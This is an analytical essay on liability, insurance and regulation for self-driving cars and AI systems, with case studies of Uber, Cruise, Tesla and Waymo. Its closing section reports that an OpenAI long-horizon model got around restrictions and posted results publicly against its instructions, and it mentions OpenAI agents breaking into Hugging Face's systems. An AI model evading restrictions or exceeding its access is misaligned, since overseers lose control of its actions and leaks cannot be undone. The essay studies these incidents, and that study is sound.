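Dawid and Muehlheusser then consider a negligence rule, under which the company pays for all the harm if its cars fall short of a set safety standard and for none if they meet it. The company has a reason to meet the standard quickly, because doing so ends its liability. It therefore spends more early on, whereas strict liability for a share of the damages would have led it to spend less.

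If the standard is between 12 and about 6.7 accidents per 100 cars, the company waits until it meets the standard and then launches. A looser standard changes nothing, because the company would wait until its cars were that safe anyway. If the standard is stricter, the company launches before meeting it and pays for every accident until it does.

The best standard in the model corresponds to about 8.5 accidents per 100 cars a year, roughly 15% more than conventional cars have. The extra accidents are acceptable in the model because some buyers value a self-driving car at more than the cost of those accidents, and because sales give the company a reason to keep improving. A pedestrian might object that the people who enjoy the car are not the people it hits.

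A minimum safety standard for launch has almost the same effect as the negligence rule. Neither improves safety in the long run, because a company that has met the standard has no further liability to avoid. A regulator would therefore have to keep tightening the standard as the technology improved, without requiring more than developers could achieve.

Courts and regulators also need to know whether a car meets the standard, and crash records at launch can't show that for deaths.

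### What a rival changes

Competition between developers weakens the case for low liability. It lowers prices, which removes the reason developers sell too few cars in Dawid and Muehlheusser's model. They may instead sell too many, because buyers ignore part of the harm. In that case, higher liability would correct both the number of cars on the road and their safety.

Competition makes liability less effective at slowing a developer down, because it raises the value of launching a month earlier but not the damages owed to a victim. A minimum safety standard works better because it stops every company from launching too early, so none falls behind by waiting. A negligence standard is weaker, since a company in a hurry can launch without meeting it and pay damages for any accident that results.

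Competition could raise or lower the risk that liability stops development altogether. Each company earns less when it shares the market, so a smaller liability bill might be enough to make it quit. But customers still get the product if any one company continues.

*Car accidents in the age of robots* (De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues, 2021) summarises research by Chen and Hua suggesting that the best level of liability depends on what makes a market more competitive. The best level rises as rivals' products become more alike, but first falls and then rises as the number of rivals grows. Lighter liability could therefore be best when a second company enters the market, even though heavier liability is best in a crowded one.

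A rival could also benefit from a developer's safety spending. Dawid, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous vehicles policy and safety investment*, again assume a single maker of self-driving cars, but in their model a safer self-driving car can avoid some crashes that human drivers would have caused. Drivers of conventional cars then gain from safety that they did not pay for. Two makers of self-driving cars would probably benefit each other in the same way, which would give each a reason to spend too little on safety.

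### When strict liability has no effect

A legal rule can also fail because it moves money without changing anyone's total loss. In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shavell (2019) imagines a future in which every car drives itself and every accident involves two of them. If A and B crash and each suffers $25,000 of harm, the accident costs $50,000.

With no liability, A and B each bear a $25,000 loss from their accident. Under strict liability for manufacturers, the maker of A's car pays B $25,000, and the maker of B's car pays A the same. Each maker recovers the expected damages from its own customers, for example by charging them per mile. A and B are fully compensated, but each has paid $25,000 for the other's compensation, so each is still $25,000 worse off. Both have only half the proper incentive to buy a safer car or travel less, just as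 they would with no liability.

Shavell proposes making the manufacturers pay the state. Each traveller then bears a personal loss of $25,000 and, through the mileage charge, another $25,000 for the other's loss. Both therefore act on the accident's full cost of $50,000. The obvious objection is that victims would no longer receive damages and would need their own insurance.

This argument applies poorly to the learning phase, when a few self-driving cars share the road with pedestrians and ordinary cars. A pedestrian hit by a robotaxi does not harm another company's customer in return. Ordinary strict liability makes the robotaxi company pay for all of the pedestrian's harm instead of none of it, which changes the company's incentives.

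### The case for strict liability on everyone

De Chiara and colleagues conclude that strict liability is better than negligence if it applies to human drivers as well as manufacturers. Their argument concerns what drivers would pay to stop driving. In an invented example, a human driver puts $300 worth of effort into care each year and still causes $200 of expected harm. A self-driving car costs its manufacturer $250 a year in care and causes $50 of harm. Switching cars would therefore save society $200 a year.

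| Rule for drivers | Rule for the manufacturer | Most a driver would pay to switch | Manufacturer's cost | Manufacturer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Strict liability | $500 | $300 | $200 |
| Negligence | Negligence | $300 | $250 | $50 |
| Negligence | Strict liability | $300 | $300 | $0 |
| Strict liability | Negligence | $500 | $250 | $250 |

Under negligence, a careful driver owes nothing for the $200 of harm and won't pay to avoid it, so the manufacturer can charge only for the effort its car saves. If development costs $100 per car, the manufacturer goes ahead when both sides face strict liability but not when both face negligence. Strict liability for the manufacturer alone leaves it with no profit, and this is close to the usual position in the United States. Strict liability for drivers alone gives the manufacturer more than the $200 society gains, so too many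 people may switch.

Dawid and Muehlheusser raise liability only for the new technology and leave the rules for conventional cars unchanged. The Barcelona team agrees that this discourages people from switching, so the conflict between them is smaller than it looks. A government that wants developers to pay for more of their accidents could avoid part of the problem by making human drivers pay for more of theirs.

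The two models differ more fundamentally on who bears the loss when the manufacturer is not liable. In Dawid and Muehlheusser's model, the car's owner is responsible and so will pay more for a safer car. In the Barcelona model, the victims are third parties, and if no one is liable, neither drivers nor manufacturers take care. Robotaxis are closer to the Barcelona model because passengers do not normally pay for a pedestrian's injuries, so market pressure from passengers would do little to protect people outside the car.

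The two teams also disagree about timing. The Barcelona team recommends strict liability while the technology is developing and negligence once it matures, because negligence also encourages potential victims to be careful. Dawid and Muehlheusser find that strict liability does most to slow investment in the early years. Their result deserves more weight on timing because the Barcelona model has a single investment decision and doesn't represent development over time.

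### Evidence on liability and innovation

In a 1988 survey by McGuire, about a third of firms said the threat of liability had led them to make their products safer, and an equal number said it had led them not to introduce new products. The firms reported these effects themselves, and managers who dislike being sued may exaggerate the harm liability does.

Viscusi and Moore studied American manufacturers in 1993 and found that liability increased innovation on average. Whether it increased or reduced innovation depended on how heavy the liability was, so the average is a poor guide for a developer whose liability is unusually heavy or light.

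Galasso and Luo found that when states reduced liability in health care, companies that supply the sector innovated less. A plausible reason is that doctors who fear being sued will pay more for safer equipment. A robotaxi company that is liable for crashes might likewise pay more for a better sensor.

In a later study of medical implants, Galasso and Luo found that greater liability for suppliers strongly reduced innovation by the companies making the implants, but had no relevant effect on the suppliers' own innovation. A supplier that earns little from implants may stop selling to their makers if each sale could bring a large claim. The same might happen if the law made chipmakers or providers of general AI models pay for accidents in products that bring them little revenue. So it matters which company in the supply chain the law makes responsible, as well as how much that company has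 to pay.

### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union is about to make software developers liable in the same way as makers of physical goods. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Software, including AI, will count as a product, and a victim will not have to prove that the developer was careless. National governments must write the directive into their own law. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

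The victim still has to show that the product was defective. The European Commission's 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, defined a defective product as one that lacked the safety the public was entitled to expect. Such a test works partly like the standard in Dawid and Muehlheusser's negligence rule. A robotaxi could be as safe as the public was entitled to expect and still injure someone, and its maker would then owe nothing under the directive.

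Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning after release affects its safety, so a developer is unlikely to avoid liability by arguing that its system was safe when sold and learned the dangerous behaviour later.

Januschewsky explains that under the directive, a faulty update, or a failure to provide a security update, can make the developer liable for as long as it controls the software. This could change the decision of a firm that sells a program early and leaves some faults in place because patches cost too much. The firm would have to weigh the cost of patches against the damages it would owe if those faults injured people or damaged property. A user who only loses money would not have a claim under the directive, according to ActuIA.

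The directive gives much less protection against accidents that AI models cause during testing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so a company like Hugging Face would have to rely on other law. It is also doubtful whether a model still in testing counts as being on the market or in service.

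A separate AI liability directive might have filled some of these gaps. The Commission proposed one in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify European law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law in October 2026. One Green member wanted it to cover testing and development as well as products on sale. A leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, already provided a full set of rules. The AI Act can require precautions, but it does not provide for compensating victims.

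### When a premium can replace a safety rule

An insurer pays the developer's damages in return for a premium, which must cover the expected claims and the insurer's own costs. Suppose the robotaxi company is liable for all $60m of harm from its four expected accidents, and the insurer adds 20% for its own costs. The premium is then $72m. A precaution that prevents one accident lowers the premium by $18m, so the company gains if the precaution costs less than that.

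This works only if the company is liable for the harm, because the insurer has no reason to charge for harm that victims bear themselves. With s = 0.3, the premium is $21.6m, and preventing an accident lowers it by just $5.4m.

The insurance premium has to change with the risk. If an insurer charges every robotaxi company the same amount per mile, a company can't lower its premium by being safer. It may even become less careful, because the insurer pays its damages. A good insurer would ask for crash records and charge dangerous companies more, though it would have to guess at the risk of a rare fatal fault.

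Insurance can solve the judgment-proof problem if the law requires it. A company with $25m would have to buy cover for all $60m of expected harm before putting its cars on the road, and would find out at once if it could not afford the risk. It has little reason to buy that much cover voluntarily, because most of the benefit would go to its victims. Compulsory insurance still needs enforcement. Dawid and Muehlheusser cite an estimate that 13% of American motorists were uninsured in 2015, although nearly every state requires cover.

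Insurers do best with accidents that are frequent, limited in size and unrelated to one another. Tran reports that major insurers are trying out policies for financial losses from chatbots' false answers, where it is relatively easy to identify the victim and measure the loss. But AI can fail in many places at once. If a thousand businesses use the same model and a faulty update makes it delete their files, an insurer that covers all of them will receive a thousand claims in a day. The insurer can cap what it pays or exclude such events, but the developer then has to pay the rest, if it can.

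Nuclear power is one precedent for insuring very large losses. Private insurers cover part of the risk, and governments often take on losses above a ceiling. Tran questions whether the public should support private AI companies this way, since their products do not clearly provide the same public benefits as vaccines or renewable energy. A government guarantee would also make premiums less effective at regulating safety unless the government charged developers for the risk. To set that charge, the government would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that private insurers had already found too hard to price.

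## What happened in self-driving tests on public roads

Uber, Cruise, Tesla and Waymo have all run unfinished self-driving cars on public roads in the United States, but they differed in how many people they exposed to the risk and which safeguards they kept. For Uber and Cruise, losing permission to drive after one accident was far more damaging than any fines.

| Developer | Exposure it chose | Safeguard it gave up | Failure that mattered most | What followed |
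|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Test cars in five cities, with paid operators | The second operator and the car's factory-fitted automatic braking | Death of a pedestrian, March 2018 | Nine months off public roads, sale of the unit in 2020 |
| Cruise | Driverless cars, mainly in San Francisco | The human driver | Dragging of a pedestrian, October 2023 | Loss of permits, end of funding in December 2024 |
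| Tesla | Customers' own cars, then robotaxis | Trained, paid supervisors | Fatal crashes under customers' supervision | Lawsuits and investigations, but no closure |
| Waymo | Supervised tests from 2009, public driverless rides from 2020 | The human driver, after 11 years | Cars in closed freeway lanes, 2026 | Freeway ban in California, other service continues |

### Uber: one operator instead of two

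On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat was streaming a television show on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the operator's inattention was the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's weak safety culture, Arizona's lax oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgment.

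Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, ready to take over, while the other logged events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that simplified the logging, and it gave both jobs to one person. Uber told investigators that this change let it run more test cars. The Tempe centre employed 254 operators for 40 cars, and with one person per car the same staff could supervise twice as many hours of driving. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including Cruise, used two people. Uber's lone operator sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and nobody sat beside her to notice if she stopped watching.

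Uber had also limited what the car could do by itself in an emergency. The crash unfolded as follows:

1. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software classified her as a vehicle, then kept switching between vehicle, bicycle and "other". It ignored her earlier positions after each switch, so it never correctly predicted her path. Uber had made no provision in it for people crossing away from a crosswalk.
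2. With 1.2 seconds left, the software calculated that a collision was imminent. Avoiding it would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed, so the software held back for one second. Uber had added this delay to avoid sudden stops for false alarms and to give the operator time to take over.
3. After that second, even the hardest permitted braking could not have prevented the crash. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard merely to soften an impact, so it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently.
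4. The operator started to steer away 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

The car, a Volvo, came with emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and nothing determined which command the brakes should follow if the systems conflicted. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the factory system avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions of her movements and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should take priority. The two systems could therefore have run together from the start if Uber had taken the time to do this engineering work first.

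An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, but this one had looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. A camera recorded her, but Uber rarely checked its recordings of operators, and investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed hers. Uber knew that operators used their phones. It caught 18 of them between April 2017 and February 2018, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB notes that people are very bad at watching an automated system for failures, and that they get worse at it as failures become rarer. A developer that relies on human supervision therefore gets less protection from it as the software improves.

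Uber's self-driving unit had over 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of road testing. Its crash record was a poor guide to its risk of killing someone. In the previous 18 months, its cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle had hit the test car in 33 of these, and the test car had struck something in only two, hitting a bent bollard in one and a parked car in the other.

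Uber knew that pedestrians might step in front of its cars before one of them killed Herzberg. Its operators routinely met jaywalkers, and it trained them on a closed course with motorised dummies that stepped out in front of the car. Its cars had driven the route where Herzberg died about 50,000 times. By September 2018, Uber's software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact in the company's own simulation of the crash. Because Uber already knew about the hazard, the crash doesn't support the argument, often made by developers, that early road use is the only way to find faults nobody has thought of.

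Uber lost more time after the crash than it could have gained by putting a single operator in each car, which it had done for less than five months. It stopped all road testing the day after the crash, Arizona suspended its permission to test a week later, and it did not return to public roads for nine months. When it did, it put two people in each car, left Volvo's braking on and installed a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away. In November 2019 it was still testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles an hour, compared with up to 45 before the crash.

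In December 2020, Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) say the Tempe crash was one of two that were enough to shut down a programme. That probably overstates the crash's effect on Uber, which was back on the road for two years before the sale and had another reason to save money in 2020, when the pandemic reduced demand for its rides. But the crash did leave the programme much slower by the time Uber sold it.

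Uber also faced few restrictions in Arizona. The state did not require developers to apply before testing, and its main condition was that somebody, inside or outside the car, could direct it if necessary. The NTSB wanted the state to make developers submit a plan for managing the risk of crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts review it before granting a permit. Federal law also bars the use of an NTSB accident report in a lawsuit for damages, so a victim's family can't rely on the best public account of what went wrong.

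### Cruise: an accident and what regulators heard about it

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran cars in San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Even a fully developed self-driving car might have hit the woman, since she landed in front of it without warning. The dragging is a clearer case of a learning-phase accident. The software did not detect that she was under the car, so it pulled over, as would be sensible after most collisions.

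Cruise then made things worse by how it reported the crash to regulators. The California DMV said Cruise had shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that the DMV had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate later concluded that employees had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection but had not pointed out the dragging. In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators.

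The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped all driverless operations that month. In December 2024, GM said it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business, after spending more than $10bn on Cruise since 2016.

Cruise's direct penalties totaled about $2.1m: $1.5m to NHTSA, $500,000 under its agreement with federal prosecutors and $112,500 to California's public utilities regulator. The injured woman reportedly settled for between $8m and $12m. If those had been the only consequences, the accident would have cost about a thousandth of what GM had spent.

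GM had spent most of the $10bn before the accident, and it attributed its exit to the time and money that expansion would take and to growing competition, so the whole sum can't be counted as a cost of the accident. But the suspension delayed any prospect of income while spending continued. The cost of the accident also can't be separated from the cost of handling it badly. A company that had described the dragging at once might have kept its permits or regained them sooner. In the decision rule, r therefore depends on a developer's honesty after an accident as well as on the accident itself.

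California had tolerated many Cruise crashes before that one. In federal reports from July 2021 to the end of 2024, Teoh and colleagues found 50 Cruise crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Of these, 41 involved driverless cars, and 38 of those happened in 2023, although Cruise stopped driverless operation that October. Waymo's driverless cars had 16 such crashes that year, but Cruise did not publish the mileage needed to compare the two companies' crash rates. The researchers thought a Cruise car was, or may have been, the main contributor in nine of its 41 driverless crashes, compared with ten of 64 for Waymo. With so few crashes, that difference could easily be chance.

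### Tesla: customers as supervisors

Tesla sells software, now called Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, that steers, accelerates and brakes while the car's owner watches the road and takes over when it fails. The owner does the job that Uber paid its operators to do, and also buys the car and pays for its electricity, so additional driving costs Tesla very little. Owners may also take much of the blame for a crash, as the driver did in *Benavides*.

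Customers are unlikely to supervise better than professionals. Uber gave its operators three weeks of training and could dismiss them for using a phone. Tesla's cars check electronically whether drivers are paying attention, but no manager reviews their performance. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the monotony of supervising such systems can wear down drivers' attention and that many drivers trust the systems too much. The NTSB had already found that inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to two Tesla crashes, in Florida in 2016 and in California in January 2018.

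Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in the United States in which Tesla's driver assistance was reportedly on, but redactions in the federal records limit what outsiders can learn about them. Companies must report a crash if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a report alone doesn't establish that the software was driving at the moment of impact or that it caused the crash.

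Tesla says that FSD has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of the company, disputes this. It counts 950 crashes from January to September 2026 in which airbags went off while Tesla's driver assistance was in use, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. It also argues that crashes have risen faster than miles driven. This may be partly because customers now use the software more on city streets, which are more complex than highways. The share of FSD miles driven away from highways rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. But airbag crashes on highways rose too, by 160%, so the shift to cities can't explain all of the increase.

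Neither side's figures show whether FSD makes driving safer. That would require knowing how often similar drivers crash in similar cars on the same roads without the software. A supervised car's record also reflects both the software and the person supervising it. If owners take over just before most failures, the record could look excellent even though the software is far from ready to drive alone.

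Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat. By October 2026, NHTSA (2026) estimated there were 1,000 Tesla robotaxis, including both the standard Model Y and the purpose-built Cybercab. The agency was considering a petition about their alleged speeding in school zones. The petitioner supplied three videos, and the agency's notice listed no crashes or injuries.

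The federal crash reports on these cars describe very different events. In July, Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, described four new ones, including a crash that officials classed as a "remote operator collision". The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* concerns a car in Dallas that drove over a pothole at about 29 miles an hour. The file lists it as a collision with a fixed object, and as a minor injury with hospitalisation because one of the two passengers claimed to have sought medical care.

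The Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, four of the eight happened during paid driverless service, at about five miles an hour or less, and the only two with reported injuries happened in faster tests with a driver on board.

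Whether four driverless crashes in two months is a lot depends on how far the cars drove. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and when the IIHS published its study in July 2026, only Waymo had released its driverless mileage. The study put Waymo's rate at 1.28 crashes per million miles, counting only those serious enough that a person might call the police. Four Cybercab crashes would match that rate over 3.1 million miles if all four were that serious, or over 0.8 million miles if only one was. The second case is plausible because Teoh and colleagues judged only about a quarter of crashes at one to five miles an hour to be worth reporting. These reports therefore don't show whether Tesla's robotaxis are about as safe as Waymo's or several times more dangerous.

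It is also unclear how much of the driving the robotaxis do themselves. Remote staff stepped in five times in the crashes that Motorhead examined. Teoh and colleagues want the government to distinguish remote workers who steer the car from those who only advise it, which the federal database does not do. If remote staff prevent many accidents, the software is less finished than the crash count suggests.

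Tesla's choices have brought lawsuits, a large verdict and federal inquiries, but no regulator has closed its programme as California closed Cruise's. Under the decision rule, Tesla has had much less reason to wait than the other three, because its customers pay for the exposure and share the blame.

### Waymo: eleven years before public driverless rides

Waymo started tests in 2009 with people behind the wheel and opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024.

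Waymo started small in each city and grew fast once the service worked. In Phoenix, its cars drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. In San Francisco, they went from 70,000 miles in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024, and in Los Angeles from 140,000 in 2023 to five million in 2024. The cars also stayed off freeways during this period. Starting small limits the number of accidents while the developer knows least about its car, but it also delays the discovery of rare faults.

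Supervised cars also crashed. Teoh and colleagues found 89 Waymo crashes between July 2021 and December 2024 that a person might have reported to the police, and 25 of them (28%) happened while a human was supervising the automation. Waymo publishes its mileage only for cars without a human driver, so nobody outside the company can calculate the supervised crash rate and check whether it is lower than the rate without a driver.

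### How Waymo's crash rate compares with human drivers'

The insurance institute's study is one of the better independent checks on Waymo, although it relies on the company's own mileage figures. Its main difficulty was that robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, while human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported.

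Teoh and colleagues started with 977 incidents from several companies. They removed those that were not real crashes, did not happen on public roads or happened while a person was driving, and two that had missing descriptions, which left 736. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, or 22%. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had driven about 50 million miles.

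| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human drivers' crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

We can conclude almost nothing from the Austin figure, because it comes from two crashes in a little over half a million miles. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate there would have been about half the human rate. The San Francisco figure is more informative. Waymo's advantage is much smaller there than in Phoenix, mainly because human drivers in San Francisco have far fewer recorded crashes per mile. Some of that difference between human drivers in the two cities may come from how often they report crashes, as well as how they drive.

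For the overall result, the researchers counted every "maybe" against Waymo, and 39 of the 64 crashes were in that category. If they had counted only the clear cases, Waymo's rate would have been 0.5 per million miles, 88% below the human rate. They also thought another party was the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes.

Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower than that of human drivers, partly because some of its cars were empty. Nobody was inside the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes, whereas a car with a human driver always has at least one person who could be hurt. Waymo's cars hit one pedestrian and were in three crashes with cyclists, which is so few that the rates for these crashes could be well above or well below those of human drivers.

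The study also can't show whether Waymo is less likely than human drivers to kill someone. None of the crashes was fatal, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles on the same kinds of road. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would therefore have had about a one-in-three chance of having none.

Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, as one would hope from a system that is still learning. However, the fall is small enough to be chance, and the mix of cities changed. The number of crashes rose from 16 to 47 because the cars drove more than four times as far, so a developer can injure more people each year even while its car steadily improves.

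Teoh and colleagues point out that the average for human drivers includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating that average doesn't mean Waymo waited long enough to avoid accidents while its cars were still learning.

### Waymo's recalls and the freeway ban

Since 2024, Waymo has moved into harder conditions, and some of its fixes have failed. In November 2026 it issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

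One Waymo recall followed a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Waymo finished installing the correction on 6 November, about two weeks before it announced the recall. This is the kind of easy repair a developer would hope for, although it came only after a crash.

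The other recall concerned cars that drove into closed freeway lanes. Waymo had already issued a recall for much the same behaviour, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that at least eight more incidents followed that recall between 1 October and 6 November 2026, when Waymo released another update.

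It is unclear whether that update worked. Wilkins reports that three more cars entered a coned-off lane a few days later. But Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates an incident with three cars on US Route 101 to 5 November, the day before the update. If both reports describe the same three cars, the incident does not show that the update failed. Either way, the first recall did not solve the problem, and Waymo announced the second before it had a complete remedy.

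The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then took its cars off freeways in all its other markets too. The company had already halted freeway rides in California once that year, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

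According to Waymo, nobody was hurt and no car hit anything in the closed lanes, so the DMV acted on broken safety limits before there was an accident. If regulators do this consistently, developers have a reason to avoid near misses as well as injuries, which moves them closer to zero-violation learning. The DMV also matched the penalty to the problem. Cruise lost its whole driverless business in California, whereas Waymo lost access to one type of road and kept the rest of its service, which covered 15 American cities by then. A limited ban does less damage to passengers and the company than a full suspension, so a regulator can impose it sooner and more often.

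Waymo's school-bus fix also seems not to have worked well. Claims Journal reports that most of the illegal passes of stopped buses happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix. The federal inquiry covers nearly 3,000 cars. In January 2026, a Waymo also struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and two federal agencies opened investigations. None of this contradicts the finding that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. A fleet can have a low crash rate overall and still endanger children getting off a bus if it handles that situation badly.

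### Planning for the first death

Waymo does not expect to avoid all fatal accidents. In October 2025, an interviewer asked its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, whether society would accept a death that a robot may have caused. She said she thought it would, according to The Independent's *Waymo co-CEO says society will accept a death*, and added that inside the company "we don't say 'whether.' We say 'when.' And we plan for them."

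The arithmetic supports her. Suppose Waymo's cars caused 81% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, in line with their reduction in injury crashes. If the cars drove 50 million miles a quarter, and human drivers caused deaths at the 2013 national rate, Waymo's cars would still cause a death about every two and a half years, and more often as the fleet grew. Most of these deaths would come from residual accidents.

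Mawakana's remark shows that a company with a reputation for caution accepts some deaths as part of operating. It is not evidence that the public will accept such a death, and she has an interest in preparing the public for one. She also said that Waymo slows down and resets "all the time", for example when it stopped to fix cars that were blocking emergency vehicles. So Waymo's caution consists largely of limiting exposure when it finds a problem, and it has never promised to wait until no accidents remain.

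### What four cases can show

Caution and survival went together for some of these four developers. Uber removed cheap safeguards and lost its programme, while Waymo moved slowly at first and now has the largest record of driverless driving. But Tesla has relied on amateur supervisors for years and is still in business, so a developer doesn't have to be cautious to survive. Tesla can also fund itself with profits from car sales, which neither Uber's self-driving unit nor Cruise could do.

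Money may explain part of Waymo's caution as well as its survival. Its parent company, Alphabet, funded 11 years of work before the public driverless service opened. A start-up with two years of cash could not have waited that long, however much its managers cared about safety. GM was rich too, but it gave up after spending $10bn, so a developer also needs an owner willing to keep paying.

Luck affects death counts most, because deaths are rare. The route on which Herzberg died was 11.2 miles long, so Uber's 50,000 trips come to about 560,000 miles. Even if the whole programme drove ten times as far, human drivers would have caused only about 0.06 deaths over that longer distance, so a programme exactly as safe as human drivers would have had about a 6% chance of killing someone. Uber's programme was probably more dangerous than that, given what investigators found, but we can't tell from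 a single death how much more dangerous. Another developer with equally careless operators might not have killed anyone.

The cases are also weak evidence of how much time developers save by accepting accidents. Tesla's system was driven far more supervised miles on public roads than Waymo's, yet Tesla's robotaxi service opened five years later. That suggests miles alone do not improve capability as fast as developers hope. But Tesla also relied on cameras, which may have made the problem harder, and its service grew to about 1,000 cars in 16 months.

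Comparisons within one company are more reliable, because its owner, technology and funding change less. Uber reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. After the crash, it found that it could keep testing with the second operator and Volvo's automatic braking restored. It had given up both for an advantage of a few months at most. Crash rates cannot be compared this way across all four companies until the other three publish their mileage as Waymo does.

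## How AI companies release first and correct later

An AI company can often correct a bad release much faster than Uber or Waymo could. Most customers use its models on the company's own computers, so it can restore an older version for everyone in about a day. This makes it practical to release successive unfinished versions to users and correct them based on what the company observes. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls this policy iterative deployment.

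### The case for early release

*How we think about safety and alignment* gives OpenAI's fullest defence of the policy. In 2019 the company initially held back GPT-2, an early text generator, because it worried about malicious use. At the time it expected AI to jump suddenly from toy problems to changing the world, so it treated weak systems with far more caution than they seemed to need. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, each of which teaches developers how to make the next one safe. OpenAI therefore writes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because real use shows the company how a model fails and how people misuse it, and society gets time to adapt to each step.

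The argument for early release is strongest when faults appear while they still do little harm. Suppose a company builds four models over two years. The first can only give advice, and the fourth can move money between a customer's accounts. All of them sometimes misread an ambiguous request. If the company releases all four, customers first encounter the fault as bad advice, and the company can correct it before any model can move their money. If it releases only the fourth, the first customers to encounter the fault lose money. In the decision rule, early release may increase the number of accidents, a, but it can lower the harm of each one, h.

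OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work alone for very long periods. Staff first used it inside the company, with limited access and monitoring. The model did things that the company's tests had not covered. In one case it got around restrictions and posted its results on a public website, although its instructions were to share them only internally. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a whole task and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and everything they missed was minor. The company then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion in the following weeks.

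This was iterative deployment with very little exposure, and it worked about as well as its supporters could hope. Even so, OpenAI couldn't fully take back the public post. It closed the post quickly, but others had already seen its idea for training a small language model faster, and six later record-setting entries in a public contest cited it. The leak did no obvious harm, but a leaked password would have been just as hard to take back.

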